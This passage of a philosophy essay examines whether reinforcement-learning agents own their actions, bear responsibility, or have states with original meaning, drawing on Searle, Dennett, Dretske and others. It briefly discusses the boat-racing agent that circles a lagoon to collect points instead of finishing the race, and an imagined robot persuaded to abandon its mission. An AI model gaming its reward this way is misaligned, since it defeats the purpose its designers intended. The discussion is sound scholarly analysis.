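The second premise, that these choices and chance together fix the policy, is true of any ordinary training run. A program that starts from the same random seed and does the same arithmetic will end with the same weights. The result can still be hard to predict. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from those it had already given. The designer also doesn't choose what happens by chance. If a maze has two equally short routes, an agent will tend to keep to whichever it happens to complete first, so the designer's choices determine that it takes a short route, but which one depends on a random number.

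The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that behaviour fixed by someone else's choices belongs to that person. In everyday life this is false. Parents who choose a piano, a teacher and a practice schedule may get their daughter to play a sonata, but she is the one who plays it. A defender will answer that parents only influence a child, while a designer and a random seed determine everything a system does. But "belongs" is still ambiguous. If it means that the behaviour came from the designer's choices, the conclusion is true but adds nothing to the causal column of the table. Move 37 and the boat are counterexamples if it means that the behaviour expresses the designer's foresight, wishes or reasons, because the designers' choices produced both and neither expresses all three.

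### Evolved rewards and manipulated agents

An action may also be an agent's own in a further sense, because the values behind it are the agent's own. People seem to have this kind of ownership, although they did not choose their basic rewards either. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto modelled evolution as a search for good reward functions. Their simulated animals lived on a small grid with boxes that could hold food. An animal's fitness depended only on how much food it ate in its lifetime, but it could be rewarded for anything. The researchers let agents learn under many different reward functions and compared their fitness. In one version, no food appeared during the first half of life. The best reward functions rewarded agents for opening boxes as well as for eating, so the agents practised opening boxes long before the boxes held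 any food.

If these experiments are a fair model, people's pleasure in sweetness or in handling new objects comes from a process that selected for something else. Daniel Dennett calls people artefacts of their genes. So if an agent's behaviour isn't its own whenever its rewards come from an outside source, human behaviour doesn't belong to humans either. Samuel anticipated this, so he offered readers a choice between magic and a mechanical human will. His own view of machines depended on the belief that people are different from them.

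Unlike evolution, a designer makes choices. Philosophers test whether this matters with stories about manipulation. In an example from Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard, and Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications and has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values. The two now think and work alike, but Mele holds that only Ann acts on her own values, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her mental life. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) apply this to machines. They argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of its history, since engineers gave it its values.

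There are at least two replies. First, the brainwashers overrode values and judgement that Beth already had, whereas an untrained network has neither. In that respect it is more like a newborn baby, whose first likes and dislikes also form without its agreement. Second, Beth's manipulators installed finished values, while the designer of a reward-trained agent sets only the reward, and the agent learns its action values from its own trials. The imitating network from the maze is a closer match for Beth, because it was trained directly on another agent's choices.

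However, the comparison with a baby is limited, because children can grow up to reject some of what they started with, while a one-task agent never becomes able to examine its reward. Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion seems right for such an agent, but the reason is that it lacks this ability. An agent that got the same reward by accident, without a designer, would be no more autonomous.

### Owning the mechanism

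On a weaker standard, the mechanism behind an action must be the agent's own, but the agent's values can come from any source. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent comes to own its mechanism by learning. He uses the example of a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move the attacker shows an arrow, and the program goes left or right. At first it chooses at random. Each successful block makes the same response to that arrow more likely, and after some training the program blocks most attacks. Räz counts these later moves as actions in a very rudimentary sense, because the probabilities behind them came from the program's own interactions with the attacker. He does not count the first moves as actions, since they come entirely from the designers' settings and a random number.

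Räz compares this program with one whose designers wired each arrow to the correct move and one that always guesses. Neither of these two owns its mechanism, since the designers chose the first program's responses and chance determines the second's. After 250 rounds, the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows. The wired program then fails every time, while a learning program that had blocked over 90% of attacks blocks fewer than 10% at first and then recovers.

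The difficult case is a program that Räz calls an improved hard-wired model. It tries a response to each arrow, keeps it if it works and switches if it fails. This program copes well with the reversal, but Räz denies it any control because its designers have told it how to react to every possible history. But the same is true of any learning rule. Q-learning, for example, also fixes how the agent will respond after any history, apart from chance. The designers of the switching program also didn't tell it what the arrows mean, since it has to find that out by trying. The switching program and a Q-learning agent therefore seem to differ in degree. Designers can survey everything the switching program might do, which they can't do for a large network.

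A difference of degree can still matter. Räz points out that a designer who wanted to store the best route to every possible target on an n-by-n grid would need n² − 1 routes, and that the number of possible grids grows exponentially once walls can stand anywhere. Beyond a modest size, nobody can write the behaviour in advance, so in practice it has to be learned. Räz also grants that the designers still determine the network's structure and the learning rule unless they leave these to the program as well. In DeepMind's 2025 work, a separate training procedure determined the rule instead of the designers, and each agent received it ready-made.

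List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a higher standard, but one that does not depend on the system's history. A system has free will if it is an intentional agent that acts on something like beliefs and desires, if it has alternatives to choose from, and if those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List does not require control over everything that shaped the agent, because no human has such control and no judge requires it before holding someone to a contract. He does not require unpredictability either. His friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, and the order is still his choice. If List is right, a system can have free will even if its designer caused and foresaw what it does, and the surprise of move 37 is not evidence of free will.

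This doesn't mean that one-task agents qualify. List excludes a chess computer that picks the highest-scoring move, because describing it as a device that maps each position to a next position explains it just as well, without mentioning choice. The agent on the three squares fails for the same reason. AlphaGo is harder to place. Its makers can describe it as a program that plays the move its search rates best, but that description doesn't explain why it played on the fifth line. List allows that a system may be too complex to explain in practice without beliefs and goals, and he would then treat it as he treats people.

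### Who is to blame

Moral responsibility requires more than ownership, and List treats free will as only one condition of it. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argued that no reinforcement learning agent can be truly responsible for what it does. Suppose an agent's reward is 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. If its action values are accurate and it makes no errors, it can only choose actions that lead to cheese, and it will get grapes only through ignorance or accident. It cannot learn to prefer grapes either, because the reward determines what counts as an improvement when it learns. By the same reasoning, an agent with a bad reward cannot learn to prefer doing good and will do good only through ignorance or accident, so the boat agent could have run a proper race only by mistake.

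Sripada considers several ways to avoid this problem. Putting the agent in a bigger world doesn't help, and random choices only make it harder to predict. An agent could learn its reward, but only by using a higher-level reward, which someone or something has to supply. Sripada also argues that experience won't correct a bad reward the way evidence corrects a bad first guess in statistics. The first guess corresponds to the action values, which learning does correct, but the reward corresponds to the rule that scores guesses for accuracy, which no amount of evidence changes.

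The argument does not support the view that the behaviour is the designer's, because it applies equally whether a designer or biology supplied the reward. Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learning agents, but he accepts that if they are, they are not truly responsible either. List would say that this standard is too strict to be useful, since courts distinguish a planned crime from a sleepwalker's accident without asking who chose the criminal's basic desires.

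Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the designer is not necessarily responsible just because the agent isn't. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and the makers and operators of a learning machine can't foresee or control its particular actions. Nobody could then fairly be blamed for some harms. But a designer who can't foresee a particular action may still foresee the kind of thing that could go wrong, which narrows the gap. A dog's owner is at fault for leaving the gate open, even without knowing which visitor the dog will bite. OpenAI's researchers did not predict that their agent would circle in the lagoon to collect points, but Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine may pursue points at the expense of the purpose they were meant to serve. Designers who reward a score therefore have reason to check what their agent is doing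 to get it.

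## Whether a machine's states can be about anything without us

AlphaGo's designers had no reason of their own for move 37, but they may still have given the program's internal states their meaning. The program computes a number for each position it considers, and people read that number as AlphaGo's chance of winning. Is the number about a game of Go in its own right, or only because people read it that way?

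### Original and derived intentionality

In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the example of the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", which is about Napoleon because it belongs to a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to share them. Many philosophers conclude that the sentence has only derived intentionality, meaning that its aboutness comes from the people who write and read it. On this view, only mental states have original intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing has by itself.

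John Haugeland's example of derived intentionality is an encyclopedia. It contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it and use it for that purpose. The same is true of a computer that answers typed questions from the encyclopedia's text, even if a naive user imagines a person at the other end. The computer is still a tool, and its answers are about the world only because of how people use them. A chess computer seems to go further, since some of its states stand for the position on the board and its goal is to beat the user. But it is still somebody's toy, so one could argue that its states are about chess only in the way that a diagram in a chess book is. The same argument would apply to AlphaGo and DQN.

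Dennett and Haugeland remark that this theme is persuasive but is not really an argument. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) also points out a difference between books and machines that may matter. A book pays no attention to its own text, which is one reason people attribute its statements to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when the evidence went against them, which suggests that the opinions would be its own. He reasons that original intentionality, unless it is a gift from God, must depend on how a thing is built and how it tends to behave in its surroundings, so anyone who denies that such a robot has it must say what the robot lacks.

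### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) made the best-known attempt to name it, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The program can answer that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't include this, because it has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story.

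Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the third batch. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They read what he hands out as answers, which eventually become as good as a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand any Chinese, although he is doing everything that a computer running the same rules as a program would do.

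The argument against machines can be set out in steps:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person can follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean.
3. So following the rules is not enough to give the symbols a meaning for whoever or whatever follows them.
4. Running a program consists only of following such rules.
5. Therefore, running a program cannot by itself give a machine original intentionality. Its symbols have only the meaning that programmers and users give them.

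This conclusion applies only to programs, not to everything people might build. Searle thinks that brains are machines and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. He considers it an empirical question whether other materials could do the same, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

The most common objection is that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a man's heart is the size of a fist and the man is not. Searle's reply does show how little reason there is to think the system understands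 Chinese, since the only evidence is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is over whether good answers are enough.

### A man inside the robot

Another objection matters more for reinforcement learning. If the computer sits inside a robot, receives pictures from a camera and controls arms and legs, its symbols have causal connections to the things they stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents this as a theory that symbols get their meaning from the agent's causal relations to the things they apply to.

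One-task agents are more like this robot than like Schank's program, which had no contact with hamburgers. In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN's inputs come from the game in progress, its actions change the next screen, and during training the score affects how its weights change. Suppose some state inside the network occurs when the ball drifts left, and this state makes the paddle move left. The ball then helps cause the state, and the state helps the paddle meet the ball, without any user having to interpret it.

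Searle answers by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He could also run DQN by receiving a long list of numbers, multiplying them by the weights, and passing out the number of an action. He could carry out the learning rule by hand too, adjusting over a million weights after each batch of experience. He would not learn from any of this that he was playing *Breakout*, or any game.

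As Searle notes, people who raise the robot objection concede that handling symbols is not enough, because they add causal relations with the world. But this concession doesn't undermine their view if their claim is about the agent in its environment and not about its program. Searle's ignorance inside the robot shows only that someone who sees just the numbers can't tell what they are about, and the same would be true of someone who saw just the electrical pulses in another person's optic nerve. Searle would say that a brain has causal powers that produce intentionality and that a program lacks them. He doesn't identify these powers, so we can't use his argument to check whether a particular trained agent has them.

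### The dog and the doorbell

Fred Dretske's 1985 lecture *Machines and the Mental* offers a different candidate for what machines lack. Beckermann quotes it at length in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*. Dretske's main example is a police dog trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. A state in the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, and in that sense it means that marijuana is present. The state also makes the tail wag. But Dretske denies that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase, because the state's meaning does not help explain why the tail wags. When Dretske himself smells marijuana and wags a finger, he does so because of what his inner state means.

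Dretske argues that a system understands a symbol only if the symbol's meaning helps to explain what the system does. He claims that the physical form of a machine's symbols explains everything the machine does and their meaning explains nothing, so machines do not understand their symbols. In a related essay, *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argues that computers do not really handle numerical information, because symbols count as information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them.

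Beckermann objects that by this standard people don't understand symbols either. If the meaning "there is a fire" itself made someone shout, they would shout at every sign with that meaning, even a sentence in a language they had never learned. People react to a sign because they have come to associate a meaning with it, and animals can do that too.

Dretske used a doorbell to try to show how meaning can have effects. The bell means that someone is at the door because ringing regularly goes with visitors, and a person who has experienced this regularity responds differently to the bell. Beckermann applies the same account to a dog, Hasso, who learns to run to the kitchen because his owner rings a bell whenever there is food there. On this account, Hasso too must be responding to the bell's meaning. If the owner then starts ringing the bell when it rains, its meaning changes, but Hasso still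 runs to the kitchen the next time it rings, so his behaviour depends on what he has learned about the bell and not on what it currently means.

The doorbell is a better standard than the police dog, but more systems meet it than Dretske wanted. The Q-learning agent in the maze meets it, because it also responds as it does because of regularities it has been exposed to, in its case between squares, moves and rewards. Dretske later made learning the centre of his theory of meaning. The hand-written maze program still fails the doorbell standard, since it has never itself been exposed to any regularity in the maze.

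### A coin tester in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, rejects the search for a missing ingredient. His argument starts with the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" after an old name for a quarter. When someone puts in a quarter, the tester enters a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. One could say Q means "genuine US quarter here now". Certain metal slugs also put the tester into state Q, and people call that a mistake, but the laws of physics explain both reactions equally well. The tester is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, only because of the purposes of the people who build, own and use it.

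The device then goes to Panama, where it works in a drinks machine that takes quarter-balboas. Quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from US quarter stock and have the same weight, thickness and diameter as US quarters, so the device accepts them. Nothing inside it has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

It is less clear when the state's meaning changed. Dennett imagines that the tester has a counter, which has recorded over 1.4 million American coins and keeps running in Panama. He asks whether this record makes accepting the first balboa a mistake, and he thinks it doesn't. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the tester because it could detect balboas, it detects the first one correctly. If the tester arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until someone puts the tester to use.

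Someone could similarly move an agent with frozen weights to a new setting. Suppose it learned to navigate a maze from the numbers of the squares, and its owner then uses it to steer a cart around a warehouse with the same layout. The inner state that corresponded to square three now corresponds to aisle three, although no weight has changed.

Philosophers who believe in original intentionality accept all this for coin testers, because they think talk of a tester's perceptions and errors is only a metaphor. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same reasoning to people. He imagines that a man called Jones unknowingly travels to another planet and looks at a "schmorse", an animal that only a trained biologist could tell from a horse. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly thinks he sees a horse or correctly thinks he sees a schmorse,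 however hard it is to discover. Dennett holds that there need not be such a fact.

### The sleeper's robot

To support this view, Dennett asks the reader to imagine wanting to experience the 25th century. The only way to get there is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, and nobody can count on distant descendants to look after it. One option is a fixed installation in a good location, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. The other is a giant robot that carries the capsule, finds energy and moves away from danger.

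The sleeper can't give the robot instructions, so it must make its own plans as circumstances change. Other people may have had the same idea, so the robot may have to compete with other robots for fuel and water and judge when to cooperate with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century. It may make bad decisions, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon its mission. It will also need to monitor its own states and be able to report on them. But if everything people build has only derived intentionality, the robot only seems to plan, see and decide, because it was built only to protect the sleeper.

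Dennett then points out that people are in the robot's position. Following Richard Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't respond quickly to danger, but bodies with brains can, and the genes in the more successful bodies get copied. People can pursue goals that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot can drift away from its mission. The argument therefore runs:

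1. If a thing exists to serve something else's interests, its states have only derived intentionality.
2. People exist because evolution built them to preserve their genes.
3. Therefore, people's states have only derived intentionality.

Dennett accepts the conclusion. He writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. In his view, if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which represents nothing and has no foresight.

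The strongest reply is that people don't get their intentionality from natural selection the way printed words get theirs from an author. The ink in an encyclopedia entry on Elba gets its content from the author's thought about Elba. Natural selection can explain why people have brains that can think about icebergs, but it never had a thought about icebergs to pass on. Evolution would then have caused people's intentionality without having any itself, much as a designer can cause a move without having a reason for it.

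This reply preserves original intentionality for people, but it also implies that the robot could have it too. In the year 2200 the robot may keep track of a river that did not exist when the sleeper lay down. The sleeper has never had a thought about that river, so the robot can't have derived its own from one. An opponent could say that the sleeper's general wish for the robot to find water covers the river, but that wish specifies it no more than the reward for winning specified move 37. Having a maker therefore doesn't settle whether something has original intentionality. Searle could agree, since his objection was to programs rather than makers.

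Another reply appeals to what people know about their own minds. Dennett quotes Saul Kripke, who finds it bizarre to suggest that he might not have direct access to what he means by "plus". Dennett thinks this feeling of certainty proves little. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which is methane. If its members meet acetylene, another explosive gas, and call it "glug", nothing in their past use of the word settles whether they are making a mistake. He concludes that there is no fact about which gas they meant. The example is convincing, but it shows only that a thought's meaning can be partly vague. The tribe's word was still about a gas, and its vagueness is not evidence that they borrowed its meaning from something else.

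### The intentional stance

Dennett bases his own account of belief on prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, as when we calculate where a stone will land. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its maker planned, as when we set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict what it will do from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. Go players took this stance toward AlphaGo. They could expect it to defend a threatened group of stones without knowing any of its weights.

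For Dennett, having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. He doesn't think this makes beliefs imaginary. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would not need to mention beliefs, but they would miss a real pattern. They could calculate where a shopper's atoms will be in an hour without noticing that anyone who wants milk and believes the shop closes at six will get there before six.

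An obvious objection is that this attributes beliefs to too many things. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. If thermostats had them too, "the mind is everywhere", and the theory could no longer explain how minds differ from thermostats or livers.

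Dennett can answer that the intentional stance is justified only when it makes prediction easier. It doesn't help us predict that a stone will fall. It helps very little with a thermostat, because "it switches the heating on when the room is cold" is as short as "it wants the room warm and believes that it's cold". It makes AlphaGo far easier to predict. On this view, belief comes in degrees, and a thermostat has the lowest degree of it. Searle wouldn't be satisfied, because he thinks that whether something has a mind must depend on the thing itself and not on what is convenient for an observer.

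Ned Block raised a different problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can keep up a sensible typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. The intentional stance predicts this machine perfectly, yet Block held that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build such a machine, but it only had to be possible in principle for Block to show that good behaviour can come from the wrong kind of process.

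Look-up tables are practical for small games. The Q-learning agent on the three squares is one, because it reads a stored value for each move. Block's reason for dismissing his machine doesn't quite apply to this agent, because no programmer filled in the values. But if what matters is the process at the moment of acting, the agent is only looking up an entry, however the entry got there. DQN is harder to dismiss on these grounds because its network computes values for screens it has never seen. Both cases show that the intentional stance describes what a system does but leaves out how, which people also want to know when they ask whether the system's states are about anything.

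### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device description states what a system does in response to each input, and an agent description states which goal it pursues. An observer starts out giving the two kinds of description equal odds and then watches the system. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions together gave to the observed behaviour, and A the probability that the agent descriptions gave to it. By Bayes' rule,

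P(agent) = A / (A + D)

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move, so it can be in 24 possible situations. Assigning one of four moves to each situation gives about 10¹⁴ different devices. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the four balloons, apart from some errors.

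Suppose the triangle moves right along a corridor for ten steps, turns up into a side passage although the corridor continues, and reaches a balloon after ten more steps. In the agent description, only the goal and the error rate are unknown. Averaged over all error rates, the probability of 20 correct moves out of 20 is 1/21. Multiplying this by 1/4, the chance of picking the correct balloon out of four, gives 1/84. The device description fits the turn poorly, because the triangle moved right ten times and up once in the same situation, with an empty square ahead after a move to the right. It gives the whole path a probability of about 1 in 2.6 million. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore about 31,000 to 1.

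Orseau and colleagues reported results for several paths, which give roughly these odds:

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

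The inefficient walk is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because it leads to a balloon that is hard to reach, and a device reacting to walls would be very unlikely to get there. The method classifies a triangle that follows the walls as a device, even though an onlooker might say that it wants to avoid them. The random path fits neither description well, but the method allows only those two. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then switched to another. The method classified it as an agent only after the researchers allowed agents to change their goals.

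This answers part of the complaint that the intentional stance applies too easily, because the observer now rejects the agent description whenever a simple reaction explains the behaviour better. But the result depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. If the triangle were heading for an unmarked corner, the method would have no goal to match it. Because the method uses only behaviour, it also can't detect Block's kind of trick, and a look-up table with the best move for every square would pass as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept a similar result for AlphaGo. They note that one of its networks plays Go at a high level by reacting to the position without searching ahead, and that "it wants to win at the game of go" still describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights.

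### Agency and the choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer has to make first. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what happens. They argue that judging any of these properties requires a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a frame, by analogy with reference frames in physics.

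The boundary of a DQN-style agent could include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. Any system has some goal if trivial goals count. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it's a rock. Mathematically, a reward function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Adaptation also depends on the frame. A frozen agent adapts if doing different things on different screens counts, but not if only changes to its policy count.

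The argument is informal, and Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of frames for later work. They show convincingly that people can disagree about whether something is an agent because they have chosen different frames. It doesn't follow that agency is purely subjective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. But physics has exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and there are no such rules yet for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by how useful they are for prediction and explanation, as in Dennett's intentional stance.

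### Whether aboutness needs consciousness

Some philosophers think this discussion misses the real difference between people and machines, which is that people are conscious. Haugeland answers the simple version of this view by remarking that nobody has much idea what consciousness is, so nobody can be sure that understanding requires it or that machines will never have it. He replies similarly to the claim that a machine can't mean anything because nothing matters to it. If a robot seemed disappointed, ambitious and easily offended, a critic would need a further test to show that it didn't really care.

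The best argument for the consciousness view starts from Dennett's own coin tester. The tester's physical state, its causes and its effects fit several accounts of what the state means, such as "quarter", "quarter or balboa" and "disc of this size and weight". Defenders of the view think the same holds for any system, however complicated. But when a woman thinks about her brother, her thought is about him and not about anyone who looks exactly like him, and she knows this without studying her own behaviour. So something beyond causes and effects must settle what her thought is about. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that it is what having the thought is like for her. If they are right, a system without experience has no states that are definitely about one thing rather than another, except where users supply the meaning.

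Dennett would deny that the woman's thought is as definite as it seems to her. It is also hard to see how an experience could make a thought definite. When someone thinks "plus", nothing in the experience contains the answers to all the sums the person has never done, yet those answers are part of what "plus" means. The view also has to explain beliefs that no one is currently aware of, such as the belief of a person in dreamless sleep that Paris is in France. Searle later answered that an unconscious state is about something only if it could become conscious, which excludes any state in a machine that has no experience.

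If the consciousness view is right, better play would not give a game-playing program original intentionality. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning would be like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which varies with the temperature but is a reading only to someone who looks at it. Neither skill at Go nor training by reward is evidence of experience. A network's states could still carry information and guide its actions, so nothing researchers might find inside a network would conflict with the view. For example, a unit in DQN might track the ball in *Breakout*, but only the researchers who found it would be thinking about the ball.

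## How training might give inner states a meaning

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), published three years after his lecture on what machines lack, describes how learning could give an inner state a meaning that doesn't depend on a user to interpret it. If Dretske was right, a unit in DQN that follows the ball in *Breakout* could be about the ball because of how training connected the unit to the paddle. Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) sets out the theory in detail before criticising it.

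### Indication, triggers and wiring

One thing indicates another when the two reliably occur together. A wide ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew quickly that year and, in a dry region, that a lot of rain fell. Indication doesn't require a mind, but it is too weak to count as meaning, because a state usually indicates many things at once and an indication can't be false. If a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ring doesn't indicate a visitor, so it can't indicate one falsely. According to Dretske, a state represents something only if it has the function of indicating it. A state can fail to perform its function, so a representation can be false.

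An engineer puts a metal strip in a thermostat because the strip bends as the temperature changes. This gives the strip the function of indicating the temperature, so if it sticks, it misrepresents the temperature. But the strip has this function only because of what the engineer knew and wanted. Dretske needed a case where a state acquires a function without anyone assigning it.

He started by separating two kinds of cause. Suppose a friend has connected a thermostat to his garage door motor, and the door opens on a warm afternoon. The triggering cause is the heat, which bent the thermostat's strip and closed a circuit. The heat doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The structuring cause explains that. It is whatever led to the connection, perhaps the friend's wish to cool the house or let the dog out.

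Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Before training, some state in its brain already occurs whenever the light is on, but it doesn't make the rat press. The rat sometimes presses by chance, and because only presses in the light bring food, the state gradually comes to cause pressing. Many other brain states could have come to control the rat's paw, but this one did because it indicates the light and the food depended on the light. What the state indicates is therefore part of the structuring cause, and no engineer had to know that the state existed. Dretske holds that the state now has the function of indicating the light and so represents it. If an electrode later produces the state in the dark, the state will misrepresent the light as on, and the rat will press the lever.

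This seems to reverse his earlier conclusion about the police dog. The chemistry of the dog's brain still explains each wag of its tail, but the dog is wired to wag its tail in that brain state because the state occurred when marijuana was present during training. By the 1988 standard, the dog has at least a very simple belief.

Lockery and Stich checked the theory against what biologists knew about *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with shocks to the tail. The gill then responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another that they hadn't paired with shocks. Learning only changed the strength of connections that already existed. Lockery and Stich argue that this is enough for Dretske, because his theory depends on why one connection strengthened and another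 didn't. Counting changes in strength also makes the theory easier to apply to neural networks, which learn by changing the weights on existing connections.

### A unit that tracks the ball

For a unit in a game player to represent the ball, it would have to meet three conditions:

1. The unit indicates where the ball is.
2. The unit's activity helps cause the paddle's movements.
3. Training made the unit cause those movements because it indicates where the ball is.

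Researchers can check the first two conditions in a frozen network by comparing the unit's activity with the ball's position, then changing the activity to see whether the paddle moves differently. The third condition is about the network's history, and a very small example shows what it requires.

Suppose a unit's activity x is 1 when the ball is to the left of the paddle and −1 when it is to the right. A weight w connects the unit to the estimated value of moving left, which is w·x. Moving towards the ball earns a reward of 1, moving away earns −1, and every move ends the run. The error is the reward minus the estimate, and the learning rule adds α·error·x to the weight, where α is the learning rate.

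Suppose w starts at 0 and α = 0.5. On the first run, the ball is on the left and the agent moves left. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, so w rises to 0.5. On the second run, the ball is on the right and the agent moves left. The estimate is −0.5 and the reward is −1, so the error is −0.5. Multiplying this by α and by x, now −1, gives 0.25, so w rises to 0.75. The success and the failure both strengthen the connection. The weight grows only because the unit's activity matches the position of the ball. If the unit instead switched between 1 and −1 at random, the updates would push w down as often as up.

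The rat had a state that indicated the light before it learned anything, but in DQN, training also shapes what each unit responds to. This doesn't seem to be a problem for the theory. The same updates that connect a unit to the paddle can make it a better indicator of the ball, because tracking the ball helps predict the score.

Dretske accepted that his theory could apply to machines. When Dennett described the robot that protects a sleeper until 2401, Dretske replied in a letter that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. However well the engineers had anticipated the robot's surroundings, its functions would at first be only those they had assigned, like the thermostat's. Once it had learned from its surroundings, some of its states could have functions of their own.

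### Two networks with identical weights

Suppose DeepMind trains one network on *Breakout*, and someone types the same weights into another by hand. The two networks respond to every screen in the same way, and each has a unit that follows the ball and moves the paddle. On Dretske's theory, the unit in the trained network represents the ball, but the unit in the copy doesn't, at least at first.

It may matter how the typist chose the numbers. An engineer who calculated them to make the paddle follow the ball would have given the unit its function, as with the thermostat. If the typist instead copied them from a printout of the trained network, the copy has its ball-tracking unit because of what that unit indicated during the original's training. Dretske told Dennett that beliefs explain behaviour that an organism has learned in its own lifetime, so a strict reading excludes the copy too.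 That would be awkward, because people copy trained networks all the time, and moving a file to another computer hardly seems enough to remove a unit's meaning.

The typist could also have produced the right million-odd numbers by hitting keys at random. The philosopher Donald Davidson told a similar story in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by an enormous coincidence, forms a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. This Swampman walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends as Davidson would. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out that he has no ancestors and no history of learning, so any theory that bases meaning on such a history implies that his words and thoughts are about nothing.

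Many philosophers find this impossible to believe. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Dan Ryder reports informally asking colleagues who favour naturalistic accounts of the mind, and finding that Swampman was their most important reason for rejecting theories of this kind. Davidson thought that the duplicate had no thoughts. It is easy to accept his point that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, since he has never met them. It is harder to accept that when Swampman ducks under a branch, he doesn't duck because he sees it.

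According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea, who has a related theory, accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content, but only at first. Swampman could come to have thoughts about branches by dealing with them. The lucky network's unit could also gain a meaning if the network went on learning. But if its owner stopped its learning, the unit would never have a meaning under Dretske's theory, however many games the network won.

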